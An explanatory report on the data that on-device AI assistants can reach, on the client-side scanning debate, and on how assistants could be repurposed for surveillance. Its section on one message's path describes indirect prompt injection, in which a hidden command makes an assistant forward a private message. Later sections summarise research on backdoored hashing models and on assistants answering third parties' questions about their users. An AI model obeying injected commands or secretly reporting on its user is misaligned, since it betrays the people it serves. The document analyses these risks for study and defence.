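# On-device AI assistants as potential surveillance agents for their operators

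## What an on-device assistant can see, and who controls it

An on-device assistant is an AI system on a phone or computer that reads the user's personal data there and answers questions about it or acts on it. Some or all of its model runs on the device, and the rest may run on a server. As of late 2026, all three companies behind the main consumer operating systems have such software: Apple has Siri AI, Google has Gemini Intelligence on Android, and Microsoft has Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what has appeared on a Windows PC's screen. Meta's agent, Muse, works on other companies' operating systems.

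Older voice assistants played a song or read out the weather, while newer ones can handle errands that draw on several apps. Privacy International, in *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant table and an invitation to everyone in the book club. The assistant would need the calendar, the contacts, a messaging app and the user's location, which phones have so far kept separate. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, describes a similar demonstration by Apple in June 2026, in which Siri searched a user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted a party invitation with the recipe in it and prepared to send it to a group chat. The assistant needs this combined access to be useful, but the same access would also make it an effective way to watch the phone's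 owner.

### The layers of a device

A phone or computer is a stack of layers. At the bottom are the hardware and its firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine. They load the operating system, which draws the screen, stores files and keeps apps apart, so that a game cannot open a banking app's files. Apps run on top of the operating system. The assistant is a program that gathers data and carries out actions. It uses a model, a trained network that turns the user's request and the gathered data into an answer. The update channel delivers new versions of all this software, and whoever controls it can change how the device behaves long after the user has bought it.

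| Layer | iPhone | Android phone | Windows PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | Apple | The phone's maker and its chip suppliers | The PC's maker and its chip suppliers |
| Operating system | Apple | Google, with changes by the phone's maker | Microsoft |
| Built-in assistant | Apple (Siri AI) | Google (Gemini) | Microsoft (Copilot, Recall) |
| Model | Apple, partly derived from Google's Gemini | Google | Microsoft and its suppliers |
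| Apps | Their developers, under Apple's rules | Their developers, under Google's rules | Their developers |
| Update channel | Apple | Google and the phone's maker | Microsoft, with the PC's maker for some firmware |

Apple comes closest to controlling every layer, though it used Google's technology for part of the model layer. According to Sullivan, Apple refined its top cloud model from Google's Gemini models, under a licence that *Bloomberg* put at about $1 billion a year. Apple runs the refined model separately from Google's consumer AI services.

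An ordinary app has to ask the operating system for the user's contacts or location, and the user sees the request. When one company builds both the operating system and the assistant, the same company makes the request and handles it. Privacy International warns that such a company may be tempted to remove the prompts, since each one slows the assistant down. The maker of the operating system also decides where its assistant runs. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, it offered the assistant to Mac users in the European Union but at first withheld it from iPhones and iPads there.

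### Operator, user and principal

An assistant's operator is the party that supplies it and can update it. This is usually the maker of the operating system or app, such as Apple for Siri AI, Google for Gemini, or Meta for Muse. The user is the person whose device and data the assistant works with. AI companies also use "operator" to mean a business that builds a product on their models. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website would be an operator in that sense, but it cannot update anyone's phone.

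A principal is a person or body whose instructions or interests an assistant serves. The user is normally one, since the assistant answers the user's questions. The operator is normally another, because it sets limits on those answers and may collect data to improve its products. An employer that manages its staff's phones can be a third. Tech Policy Press observed that users often treat assistants as personal tools, although the companies that own the assistants control access to the data.

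### How data reaches the assistant

The screen is the most general route. The operating system assembles the picture that the user sees, so it can pass a copy of that picture, or the text in it, to an assistant without the cooperation of the app that drew the window. Apple's Onscreen Awareness lets a user ask Siri AI about whatever is on display. MacRumors found that the June 2026 test version could read text, analyse images and take questions about any app the user had open. On Android, Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes separate switches for the screen's text and for a screenshot, and a setting called Intelligent Screen Context, under which Gemini can infer from the wording of a question that it should check the screen. Once the user has turned on Recall, it takes a snapshot every few seconds, whether or not the user asks a question.

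A company without its own operating system can gain access to other apps through accessibility permissions, which exist for people who cannot see a display or use a touchscreen. A screen reader receives the text and labelled buttons of each window in structured form, and other accessibility tools can press those buttons for the user. An agent with the same permission can read and operate nearly every app. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, names Muse among the third-party agents that encourage users to grant deep permissions during set-up, and writes that many of these agents rely on accessibility settings. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, so she has a stake in the dispute, but she also has engineers who have studied it.

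Notifications reveal more than users may expect, because the operating system shows them outside the app that sent them, often with the sender's name and the opening words of a message. On Android, Gemini can read them once the user turns on the Device Assistance setting. That setting also controls basic functions such as timers, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, thinks most people already have it on, according to the anoni.net community's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026).

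App interfaces give the app's developer more control. The developer defines the actions and data requests that an assistant may use, such as "send a message" or "find a booking". Apple collects these actions in its App Toolbox. Google lists cooperating apps under Connected Apps, where the user chooses which ones Gemini may reach. Signal has never joined that list, so Gemini cannot request its messages this way, though it can still read them from the screen or from a notification if the user has allowed that. Gemini Intelligence can also work through an app step by step on the user's behalf. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) gives the example of finding a class syllabus in Gmail and putting the required books in a shopping cart.

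Searching every file for each question would be slow, so the operating system keeps an index of what is on the device. Siri AI uses the index of Spotlight, Apple's search tool, which covers messages, emails and photos, as well as other companies' apps if their developers have connected them. In iOS 27, Apple merged Siri and Spotlight on screen, so a user who pulls down to look for an app or a contact now also invokes Siri, as Klosowski (2026) noted in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27*. Whittaker also raises the possibility that an agent could take an app's content directly from the device's file system, but does not report a case of this happening.

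Finally, the assistant can see what it has stored itself. The Siri app keeps past conversations and copies them to the user's other Apple devices. In October 2026, iOS 27.2 let Siri AI recall those conversations and draw on voicemails, photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, and Safari's browsing history. Such a memory can hold information that no single app had. In Privacy International's example, Spotify may have a record of someone playing a list of depressing songs, while an assistant can combine that with the latest text messages, and who sent them, to infer the reason. Withdrawing the assistant's access to an app later does not by itself erase such an inference.

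### Where the processing happens

"On-device" describes where the data starts. Whether it stays there varies by system and sometimes by request.

For Siri AI, Apple states that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, however, a request may go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI work, which Apple says neither store the data nor make it accessible to the company. Those servers also analyse requests to determine how best to respond, so they can receive a request that the phone ends up answering by itself. The anoni.net community reported that nothing on the screen shows where a request was processed, although users can switch on a log and export it afterwards. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a product manager confirmed that Apple provides no way to allow only the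 on-device features.

Apple stores usage data, such as whether the user sent a message. It also stores search queries made through Siri to improve its products, unless the user turns that off. It files the request data under a random, changing identifier rather than the user's account. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* is fairly specific on these points but does not mention Onscreen Awareness, so a reader cannot learn from it whether a question about an open chat sends the servers a picture of the chat, only the text, or neither.

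Google says that when a user taps a suggestion that Gemini offers over an app, Gemini uploads what is on the screen or in the file. 9to5Google reported that Magic Cue, which brings up relevant details during calls and chats on Google's Pixel phones, uses a small model on the phone and larger ones in Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute* describes that service as a sealed part of Google's cloud for sensitive data that one might expect a phone to process itself. Brooks's announcement of the app automation in Gemini Intelligence promises privacy and control but does not state where the model runs. As Beebom summarised Google's stated safeguards, the features are off until the user opts in, can access only the apps that the user allows, and show a notice at the top of the screen while a task is running.

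Recall is the most local of the four. Microsoft has said since the launch in May 2024 that snapshots stay on the PC, and later added that neither it nor anyone else receives them or the associated data. After critics attacked the first version for its poorly protected database, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and encrypted the stored data. Privacy International lists the findings of the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tested the relaunched version in April 2025. The snapshots were indeed encrypted, but after the initial set-up a PIN was enough to open them, the filter for sensitive data was unreliable, and Recall still captured messages that the sender had set to disappear. Keeping the data on the device kept it off Microsoft's servers but gave it little other protection.

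Whittaker describes the permissions that Muse requests, but not where Meta processes the data Muse reads. She reports that even for the built-in assistants, Signal's developers spent months doing forensic work on Android and iOS to find out what happens when an assistant reads an app's data, because they could not learn this from the documentation.

### Why encryption stops at the screen

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which only the communicating devices can undo. The sender's app scrambles the text with a key that the service does not have, so the service's servers relay the text without being able to read it. The recipient's app unscrambles it and passes the readable text to the operating system, which displays it.

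Encryption stops protecting a message once the recipient's device decrypts it. The device has to hold a readable copy because a person cannot read scrambled text, and any software that can capture the screen can capture the message without breaking the encryption. The same is true on the sender's device until the app encrypts the text.

Even before AI assistants, the maker of an operating system could have written code that copied the screen, and malware has long done so. Companies now advertise screen reading as an ordinary function, and its results may be sent to a server or kept in a lasting record. Whittaker calls this an existential threat to Signal, which now blocks screen capture where it can. How much a message is exposed depends on the assistant. Recall keeps its snapshots on the PC. If Apple's description is accurate, Private Cloud Compute keeps no content from requests to Siri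 AI, but by default Apple stores search queries made through Siri. Google keeps a history of Gemini conversations by default.

### One message, from the sender's phone to the recipient's assistant

Suppose that Ana, who has an iPhone, sends Ben, who has an Android phone, a WhatsApp message about the result of a medical test.

Apple may be involved while Ana is still writing the message. Apple announced that Siri now proofreads as people type, including in most other companies' apps, but did not say in the announcement where the proofreading takes place. If Ana dictates the message through Siri, the text may go to Apple's servers. Before Siri AI came out, EFF reported that Siri sent Apple the text of dictated WhatsApp messages and the recipient's phone number, and that Apple called this expected behaviour. If Ana composed the message with Gemini on an Android phone instead, Google would receive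 it. According to EFF, Google kept such conversations by default and allowed human staff to review them. Even with the history switched off, it kept them for 72 hours.

WhatsApp then encrypts the message. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and the network companies in between carry it without being able to read it.

WhatsApp decrypts an incoming message on the recipient's phone and shows a notification. If the recipient has allowed Google's Gemini assistant to read notifications, Gemini then has the text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found nothing in Google's documentation about what its notification feature at the time collected or sent to the company. When EFF asked, Google replied in general terms about protecting data, and EFF concluded that no technical barrier stopped Google from reading the text.

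Ben opens the chat and asks Gemini what the test result means. If Gemini uses the screen as context, the message goes to Google, along with whatever else is visible, such as Ana's name and the earlier messages. If Ben instead asks WhatsApp to summarize the chat, WhatsApp processes the messages on servers with secure hardware, which Meta designed to keep its own staff from seeing inside. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that undermined this design before launch, all of which Meta has since fixed. If Ben has installed Meta's agent, Muse, and given it permission to read other apps, it can read from the screen a message that Meta could not read in transit.

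Ben may also use WhatsApp on a computer. If Recall is running on a Windows PC, it can save a picture of the chat in its local database, where anyone who has the PC and its PIN may find it. On a Mac, a chatbot with access to messages would involve another company, the chatbot's maker. OpenAI offers such a feature for Apple's Messages app, and told *TechCrunch* that message content stays on the user's computer.

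The last party that could control the assistant is a stranger. An assistant reads emails and web pages in the same stream as the user's instructions, so it may act on a command hidden in that text. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An assistant is vulnerable to this if it can read private data, take in untrusted text and send information out, and Sullivan points out that the new Siri can do all three. A hidden command could direct Ben's assistant to forward Ana's message.

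Ana has no say in most of this. Since iOS 27.2, iPhone users can choose apps that Siri AI may not read. Klosowski (2026) welcomed this setting, which EFF had campaigned for, in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. The setting applies only to the phone where the user turns it on. In late October 2026, Gemini's screen setting could not exclude individual apps, so Ben would have to turn it off entirely to keep Gemini from seeing one chat. Ana cannot see which of these settings Ben has chosen. As the Freedom of the Press Foundation noted, people do not always know whether the other person has let a company's chatbot into the conversation.

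## Client-side scanning: how it works and what the debate established

Client-side scanning systems check content on the user's own device (the "client") for targeted material and can reveal a match to someone else. The debate has mostly concerned images of child sexual abuse, although the EU has also raised terrorism and organised crime. Many companies already check for abuse images on their servers. End-to-end encryption prevents these server checks, but a scanner on the phone can still read the messages there, and so can an AI assistant.

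### Examining, acting and reporting

Software that checks content on a phone may also act on the result there, by warning the user or blocking a message, and may report the result to someone else. A phishing filter checks links and warns the user but doesn't report the result. It would become client-side scanning only if it had a reporting channel, meaning any path by which the result of a scan leaves the device.

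Alec Muffett, who has written a guide to encrypted messaging, asks whether a feature leaks even one bit of information, a single yes or no, to a third party. Muffett also asks whom the software serves and whether the user can avoid it. WhatsApp's phishing warnings pass. Google's plan to have a model on the phone monitor calls also passes, as long as no log or signal leaves the phone. Muffett notes that a government could demand such a signal later.

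The nudity warning that Apple planned in 2021 for children's accounts in its Messages app is harder to classify. According to a security review by Apple (2021), a model on the phone would check each image and warn the child, and Apple would receive nothing. If the child was under 13 and the parents had asked for notifications, continuing past two warnings would send the parents a message without the image. That version would therefore report to the family, but not to Apple or the police.

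| Feature | What it examines | What it does on the device | Who else receives a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's phishing warning | Links in messages | Warns the user | Nobody |
| Apple's nudity warning, as planned in 2021 | Images that a child sends or receives | Warns the child | Parents, for some children under 13 |
| Apple's detection of abuse images, as planned in 2021 | Photos on their way to iCloud | Nothing that the user would notice | Apple, after enough matches, then a child-safety organisation |
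| Green Dam, a filter that China required on new PCs from 2009 | Pornography and political keywords | Filters content | The authorities |

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the best-known critique of client-side scanning, uses the term more broadly to include systems that only notify the user. The narrower sense is more useful for AI assistants, which already examine private content and act on it. To turn an assistant into a scanner, its operator would need to add a target and a reporting channel.

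### Matching a list and classifying with a model

A scanner can look for copies of known images, or it can judge whether a new image is of a certain kind.

To find copies, client-side scanning uses hashes, which are short codes computed from files. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a different code, so resizing a picture is enough to hide it. A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when the image changes slightly. Apple's version, NeuralHash, first turns the image into a long series of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), it then reduces each number to a single bit. In effect, each bit shows which side of a dividing plane the point is on. Similar images lie close together, so they usually fall on the same side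 of every plane. NeuralHash requires two codes to be identical for a match, while Microsoft's older PhotoDNA also accepts codes that are numerically close.

Hashes also solve a legal problem, since companies in many countries are not allowed to keep abuse images for comparison. Organisations with legal permission to keep the images supply the hashes. The main ones are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. The method is still spreading on servers. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the UK regulator has extended it to more sites, including pornography services.

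A hash list cannot contain an image that nobody has reported. Generative AI has made this gap more serious. The IWF found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. To detect new images, and most video and text, a scanner needs a classifier, which is a model trained on examples to separate targeted material from the rest. But a classifier makes more mistakes than a good hash because it matches on resemblance to a category rather than to a specific picture.

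Hash matching and classifiers are both harder to protect on a phone, where outsiders can take the software apart. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz, who showed that a PhotoDNA hash can be turned back into a 26-by-26-pixel thumbnail, sometimes clear enough to identify a person. Attackers can also recover training examples from some classifiers. A leaked hash list or model could therefore harm the children it was meant to protect.

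### Apple's 2021 design

Apple announced its system in August 2021. It would look for known abuse images among photos that a user was uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. It would not check anything on a device where iCloud Photos was off.

Apple would first collect hashes from child-safety organisations and keep only those that at least two of them, under different governments, had submitted independently. It would then blind the list by transforming each hash with a key known only to Apple, as Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, explained on the blog Educated Guesswork. Every iPhone would carry the blinded list in its operating system, and nobody without the key could read the original hashes from it.

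When the user uploaded a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash and compare it with the blinded list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two parties have in common without exposing the others. The user could not find out whether a photo had matched. The phone would attach to each photo a safety voucher, an encrypted package containing the hash and a reduced copy of the picture, such as a low-resolution version.

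Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the voucher as having two layers of encryption. Apple's servers could remove one layer only if the photo matched the list. Removing the other layer required a key that Apple could assemble only after enough matches, through a technique called threshold secret sharing. In Apple's example, someone splits a secret into a thousand shares, and any ten can reconstruct it, but nine reveal nothing. Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matching photos. Phones would also replace some vouchers with dummies so that Apple could not count an account's matches below the threshold.

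Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open only the matching vouchers. Its servers would check the reduced copies with a second perceptual hash, and then an employee would review them. If they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police.

### Why the threshold was 30

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images, and three of them falsely matched the list. For its calculations, Apple assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion.

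At one error per million photos, a library of 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false match. With a threshold of one match, Apple would therefore wrongly flag about a tenth of accounts with libraries that size.

If errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* false matches is approximately λ^k × e^(−λ) / *k*!, where λ is the average number of false matches. For 30 matches, the divisor 30! is about 2.7 × 10³², so the chance for this user is about 3 in 10⁶³. With a million photos, λ is 1 and the chance is about 1.4 in 10³³. A threshold of 15 would have kept the chance below one in a trillion for that library. With a threshold of 30, a library would need about 5.8 million photos for the chance to reach one in a trillion. Apple assumed that every library was larger than the largest actual one, which helps to explain the high threshold.

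The calculation assumes that false matches are independent, but someone who takes 30 nearly identical pictures in a row may get the same hash for all of them. One accidental match could then become 30 unless the system counts duplicates once. The calculation also leaves out false matches that someone creates on purpose.

### The extracted hash function and the end of the plan

Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in iOS 14. Outside programmers took barely two weeks to extract it. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous developers had created harmless images with the same hash as a chosen target and released a tool for making more. Researchers also found accidental collisions (different images with the same hash) in ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million images.

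Since the system treated images with the same hash as the same image, an attacker could in principle have sent someone 30 harmless-looking pictures that counted as abuse images. But the attacker would have needed the hash of an image on the list, which the blinding concealed, and the victim would have had to upload the pictures to iCloud. Apple also kept its second hash function on its servers to catch this kind of manipulation, and a reviewer would have seen that the pictures were innocent. The collisions showed that Apple could not keep the algorithm secret once it was on people's phones and that attackers could try to swamp the reviewers with false matches, but they did not show that the police would have received false reports.

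Apple delayed the launch and dropped the plan in December 2022. At the time, as Cult of Mac recalled, Apple said only that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data". Apple (2023) explained the decision more fully in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the system back. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple could not build it without endangering users' security and privacy. He argued that scanning would give data thieves new points of attack, and that a system for one government could lead others to demand the same for different kinds of content. He also mentioned parents whom other platforms had wrongly flagged over ordinary pictures of their babies. That concern applies more to classifiers than to Apple's design, since a parent's new photo would not be on a list of known images.

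Apple's position on misuse changed between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 it promised to refuse any request to add other images to the list, and pointed to audits that could confirm this. In 2023 Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religion.

### What is lost without detection

Child-protection organisations object that giving up detection also harms people. Survivors are violated again each time another copy of their abuse circulates. The Heat Initiative told Apple that the company's system would have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud, and that finding them respects the privacy of the people they show.

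*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) is the most detailed defence of scanning. Ian Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency. They wrote in their own names and did not present the paper as government policy.

Levy and Robinson report that NCMEC received 29.4 million reports worldwide in 2021, many of them about images that people had passed on in disgust or as a bad joke. NCMEC sent 102,842 reports to Britain's National Crime Agency, which referred 20,038 to local police forces. In the same year, British police arrested or interviewed over 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they cannot say how many of these outcomes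 resulted from the reports, because the data do not link them. Detection produces thousands of investigations, but the figures do not show how many children the police would have failed to reach without it.

Recent German experience is also hard to interpret. An EU law that let companies voluntarily scan messages lapsed in 2026, yet the federal police still received more than 10,000 tips a month, according to Meister (2026) in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* ("Still masses of tips about child abuse"). The supply of tips evidently did not depend on that law, but we cannot infer from this what would happen if companies could no longer detect abuse images at all.

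Some measures that child-protection groups ask for do not require a reporting channel. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* calls for upload prevention, in which software stops a known abuse image before it enters an encrypted service. The IWF helped to test such a tool and thought it promising, but only alongside other measures. A version that blocks the image without reporting it would pass Muffett's test. However, the police would not learn who tried to send it, and Levy and Robinson insist that removing images is not enough when a child may be in danger elsewhere.

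### False alarms and base rates

Abelson and colleagues argue that scanning would fail at the scale of a modern messaging service. Suppose that people send a billion messages a day and that one in a million is illegal, or 1,000 in total. A scanner that finds 90% of the illegal messages flags 900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal messages, it produces about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

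This is a base-rate effect. The scanner correctly clears 99.9% of legal messages, but legal messages are so much more common than illegal ones that false flags far outnumber correct ones. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each flag, one day's flags would take more than 8,000 hours to review. Strangers would also read a million legal private messages every day.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, and Levy and Robinson have a good reply on this point. They report that large private tests of PhotoDNA found about one false match in 50 billion when nobody was trying to fool it. The table uses the same billion messages and 90% recall but varies the false-positive rate, treating each message as one image.

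| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the example above) | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in a million (Apple's cautious assumption for NeuralHash) | 1,000 | 47% |
| 3 in 100 million (Apple's measurement) | 30 | 97% |
| 1 in 50 billion (PhotoDNA, from Levy and Robinson) | 0.02, or one every 50 days | Over 99.99% |

The base-rate argument is weak against a well-made list of known images but strong against a classifier that looks for new images or suspicious text. Abelson and colleagues cite a list of some 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that the EU police agency Europol uses to search messages. Scanning everyone's phone for these words would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Levy and Robinson themselves use the same reasoning against proposals to find abusers with AI that sees only metadata, such as who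 contacts whom. They write that offenders are so rare among users that such a system would lead to many innocent people being accused, with no message content to clear them.

Levy and Robinson do support classifiers where a mistake does less harm. In one proposal, a language model on a child's phone looks for signs of grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. It warns the child and suggests reporting the conversation. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary warning, though they accept that this could damage an innocent relationship and that users may start to ignore frequent warnings. For cases where the phone does report a match, they point to existing checks, usually by a moderator at the company, then NCMEC, then the national police.

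### Evasion

The scanner runs on the offender's own device, so the offender can experiment with it. Abelson and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of the tested images escape detection. Loosening the matching criteria to catch the altered images would flag too many others for people to review. Offenders can also modify the app or switch to one without a scanner, leaving mainly law-abiding people under observation.

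Levy and Robinson concede much of this for offenders who trade images with each other, but reply that evasion matters less in some other forms of the problem. In grooming, the scanner runs on the phone of the intended victim, who has no reason to disable it. Scanning could also stop less committed offenders before they go further. On altered images, they say they know of no real attack on perceptual hashing in over a decade of widespread use.

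The point about victims' phones is convincing. The record of the past decade is less convincing because companies built it by scanning on their own servers, where attackers could not study the software. Outsiders extracted NeuralHash, Apple's on-device image-matching software, within weeks of its announcement.

Putting the scanner in the operating system could stop people from switching apps to avoid it, but Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner there could monitor every app, record passwords and turn on the microphone. Apple's design avoided this by checking only photos being uploaded to iCloud. Built-in AI assistants are not limited in this way, since they use information from the screen and from many apps at once.

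Extra code can also let attackers in. China's Green Dam had a flaw that allowed any website its user visited to take control of the PC. Levy and Robinson answer that a messaging company would write and update its scanner like the rest of its app, and that no responsible government would insist on supplying the code.

### Changing the target

Critics argue that client-side scanning could be abused because a scanner looks for whatever is on its list. Users cannot inspect the list, because publishing the images on it would be a crime. The people who compile or distribute the list can change it, and governments can pressure them. Abelson and colleagues conclude that only policy would keep the scanner from looking for other material. Extending the scanner from images to text would take a software update.

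The authors' clearest precedent is Green Dam, which was advertised as a pornography filter but also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. They also doubt that Apple could have resisted pressure for long, since it had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres under a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Requiring each hash to come from organisations under two different governments would not help if those governments cooperated, as Russia and Belarus might.

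An attacker might not need to add an entry that looks suspicious. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could alter a real abuse image until it had the same hash as a different picture, such as a photo of a protest. The organisation compiling the list would see an abuse image and accept it, and phones would then flag the protest photo.

Levy and Robinson propose two defences against tampering. First, child-protection organisations could agree on a single list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that any change would show, while auditors checked the contents in private. Second, a company moderator would look at each match, so even if NCMEC itself dishonestly added a protest photo to the list, the moderator would see that it was not an abuse image. Levy and Robinson also say they know of no law that an oppressive government could use to force NCMEC or the IWF to add an image.

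These defences would make secret tampering much harder. They would do less against a government that openly orders a company to use a different list and instructs its moderators accordingly, because the protection then depends on whether the company can refuse.

### From searching suspects to searching everyone

The deepest objection to client-side scanning is that it searches everyone without suspicion, which would be true even if the scanner made no mistakes and nobody misused it. A wiretap normally targets a suspect and requires a judge's permission. Client-side scanning can also reach files that the owner never meant to send. Abelson and colleagues call it bulk interception spread across many devices. They add that the cost of surveillance has been a safeguard. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, but once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person costs almost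 nothing.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) argue in *When PETs misbehave* that client-side scanning lets the authorities learn something about every user, even if, as supporters can reply, an innocent person's data never leaves the phone. If the scanner works, the authorities can infer from the absence of a report that it found nothing illegal on that device. They learn this without the warrant that would normally justify it. They learn little about each innocent person, but the whole population loses the protection of the warrant requirement.

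The debate also concerns what end-to-end encryption promises. In 2023 REPHRAIN, a UK research centre, published its *Evaluation Report* on five government-funded prototype scanning tools. The report includes guidance for cases where the tools did not meet its criteria. A post on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), praised the evaluators but called the project dishonest from the start. The post argued that end-to-end encryption should prevent outsiders from learning anything about a message, including whether it is illegal.

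Levy and Robinson consider that definition too academic for services with billions of users. They cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries by ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. Over 75% thought detecting child sexual abuse was at least as important as their own privacy. But ECPAT had an interest in the result, and people who support the aim could still object to a scanner on their own phones.

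Levy and Robinson also argue that antivirus software and fraud detection already inspect the data on people's devices for signs of crime, and that all users benefit if fewer people receive or share abuse images. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues maintain in the journal version of *Bugs in our pockets* (2024) that antivirus software protects the person who runs it, while a scanner works against that person. Levy and Robinson acknowledge the concern that a phone may act for a third party and incriminate its owner. They know of no simple technical solution and say that the decision needs democratic debate.

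## From a fixed list to any question: how an assistant could be turned to surveillance

A client-side scanner finds what its makers have put on a list or trained a classifier to recognise. An assistant built on a language model doesn't need a list or a specially trained classifier, because the user can describe the target in a sentence, such as "find the email about the boiler". Anyone else who could instruct the assistant could have it search for something different.

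The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in January 2025 on the blog Cryptography Engineering that AI assistants could be turned to surveillance. Companies were adding AI to phones to summarise messages and listen for scam calls, while lawmakers in Britain and the EU were debating whether to require scanning for content that can't be matched against a fixed list. The EU had considered detecting grooming in text and speech. The British proposals extended to hate speech and fraud, and one amendment covered images of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. Green thought such plans had stalled partly because software that understands private conversations is hard to build and companies had resisted building it, but companies are now choosing to build it for their assistants.

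Green imagines the police asking a person's assistant whether its user might have abuse images, has written hate speech in private notes or could be cheating on taxes. Once a capable assistant is on the phone, Green argues, it does not matter whether the model runs there or on a secure server. What matters is "who is given access to talk to it". The argument has five premises:

1. The assistant can read nearly everything on the device.
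2. It can answer arbitrary questions about what it reads.
3. A new question costs almost nothing.
4. Someone other than the user can put the question.
5. The answer can leave the device.

If all five premises are true, whoever can put questions to the assistant can watch the user for anything they can describe in words. The first three premises also describe a useful assistant, so an operator could not make them false without making the product worse. Most of the disagreement is about the last two, which depend on how the operator has built the assistant and how the operator might change it. The argument is about what could happen and includes no evidence that any operator has done it.

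### How far a narrow scanner can be repurposed

Two groups of researchers have tested how someone could redirect an image scanner, which is a much more limited tool than an assistant.

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who wants to watch a place through other people's phones. For example, if visitors take photos in an art gallery and the scanner's list contains hashes that match views of the room, their phones will flag those photos as illegal. Whoever receives the flagged photos can then see the room and the people in it.

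The researchers used 100,000 animal pictures as a stand-in for a list of abuse images. They planted entries by slightly altering other animal pictures, so that each still looked like an animal to a person but had a hash close to that of a view of the target place. They tested four tourist sites, using photos from Instagram, and two rooms they filmed themselves. They tried two hash functions, Apple's NeuralHash and PDQ, which Facebook uses on its servers. The table shows the share of new photos of each place that the scanner flagged when the planted entries equalled 5% of the list.

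| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 28% | 38% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |
| Room 1 | 57% | 29% |
| Room 2 | 85% | 59% |

The average is 45% for NeuralHash and 36% for PDQ, so the paper's headline figure of over 40% fits NeuralHash better. NeuralHash did best in the two rooms, which the researchers could film from many angles beforehand.

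Overall, the attack caught 57% of photos when little had changed since the attacker filmed the scene, but 36% under different lighting and 32% when someone had moved the furniture. Moving the furniture lowered the rate much more for PDQ than for NeuralHash. With NeuralHash, the rate fell from 65% to 22% when a person filled a quarter of the picture, and to zero when they filled more than about a third, which limits the attack's use for finding out who was there.

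The matching rule limits the result more. Hooda and colleagues let the scanner accept near matches, and set the rule so loosely that about 1% of innocent pictures also matched. Apple's 2021 design accepted only identical hashes, and Apple assumed one false match in a million. At 1%, a billion innocent images would produce ten million false flags, more than any company could review. A stricter rule would prevent most of the surveillance, but NeuralHash would then catch only 2% of moderately altered illegal images instead of 40%. The danger is therefore greatest when a scanner's makers have loosened the rule to catch altered illegal images.

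Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained an image-hashing model to match copies of images, its public task, while secretly giving all photos of one chosen person similar hashes, so that a single planted entry on the list would match them. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the model to messaging companies for scanning, for example under a government mandate.

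They did this for ten people. The median model flagged 67% of new photos of its target, compared with about 1% for an ordinary model. It matched copies as well as the ordinary model and did not recognise anyone else's face, so routine tests would show nothing odd. A single model trained to find all ten people still flagged 51% of their photos.

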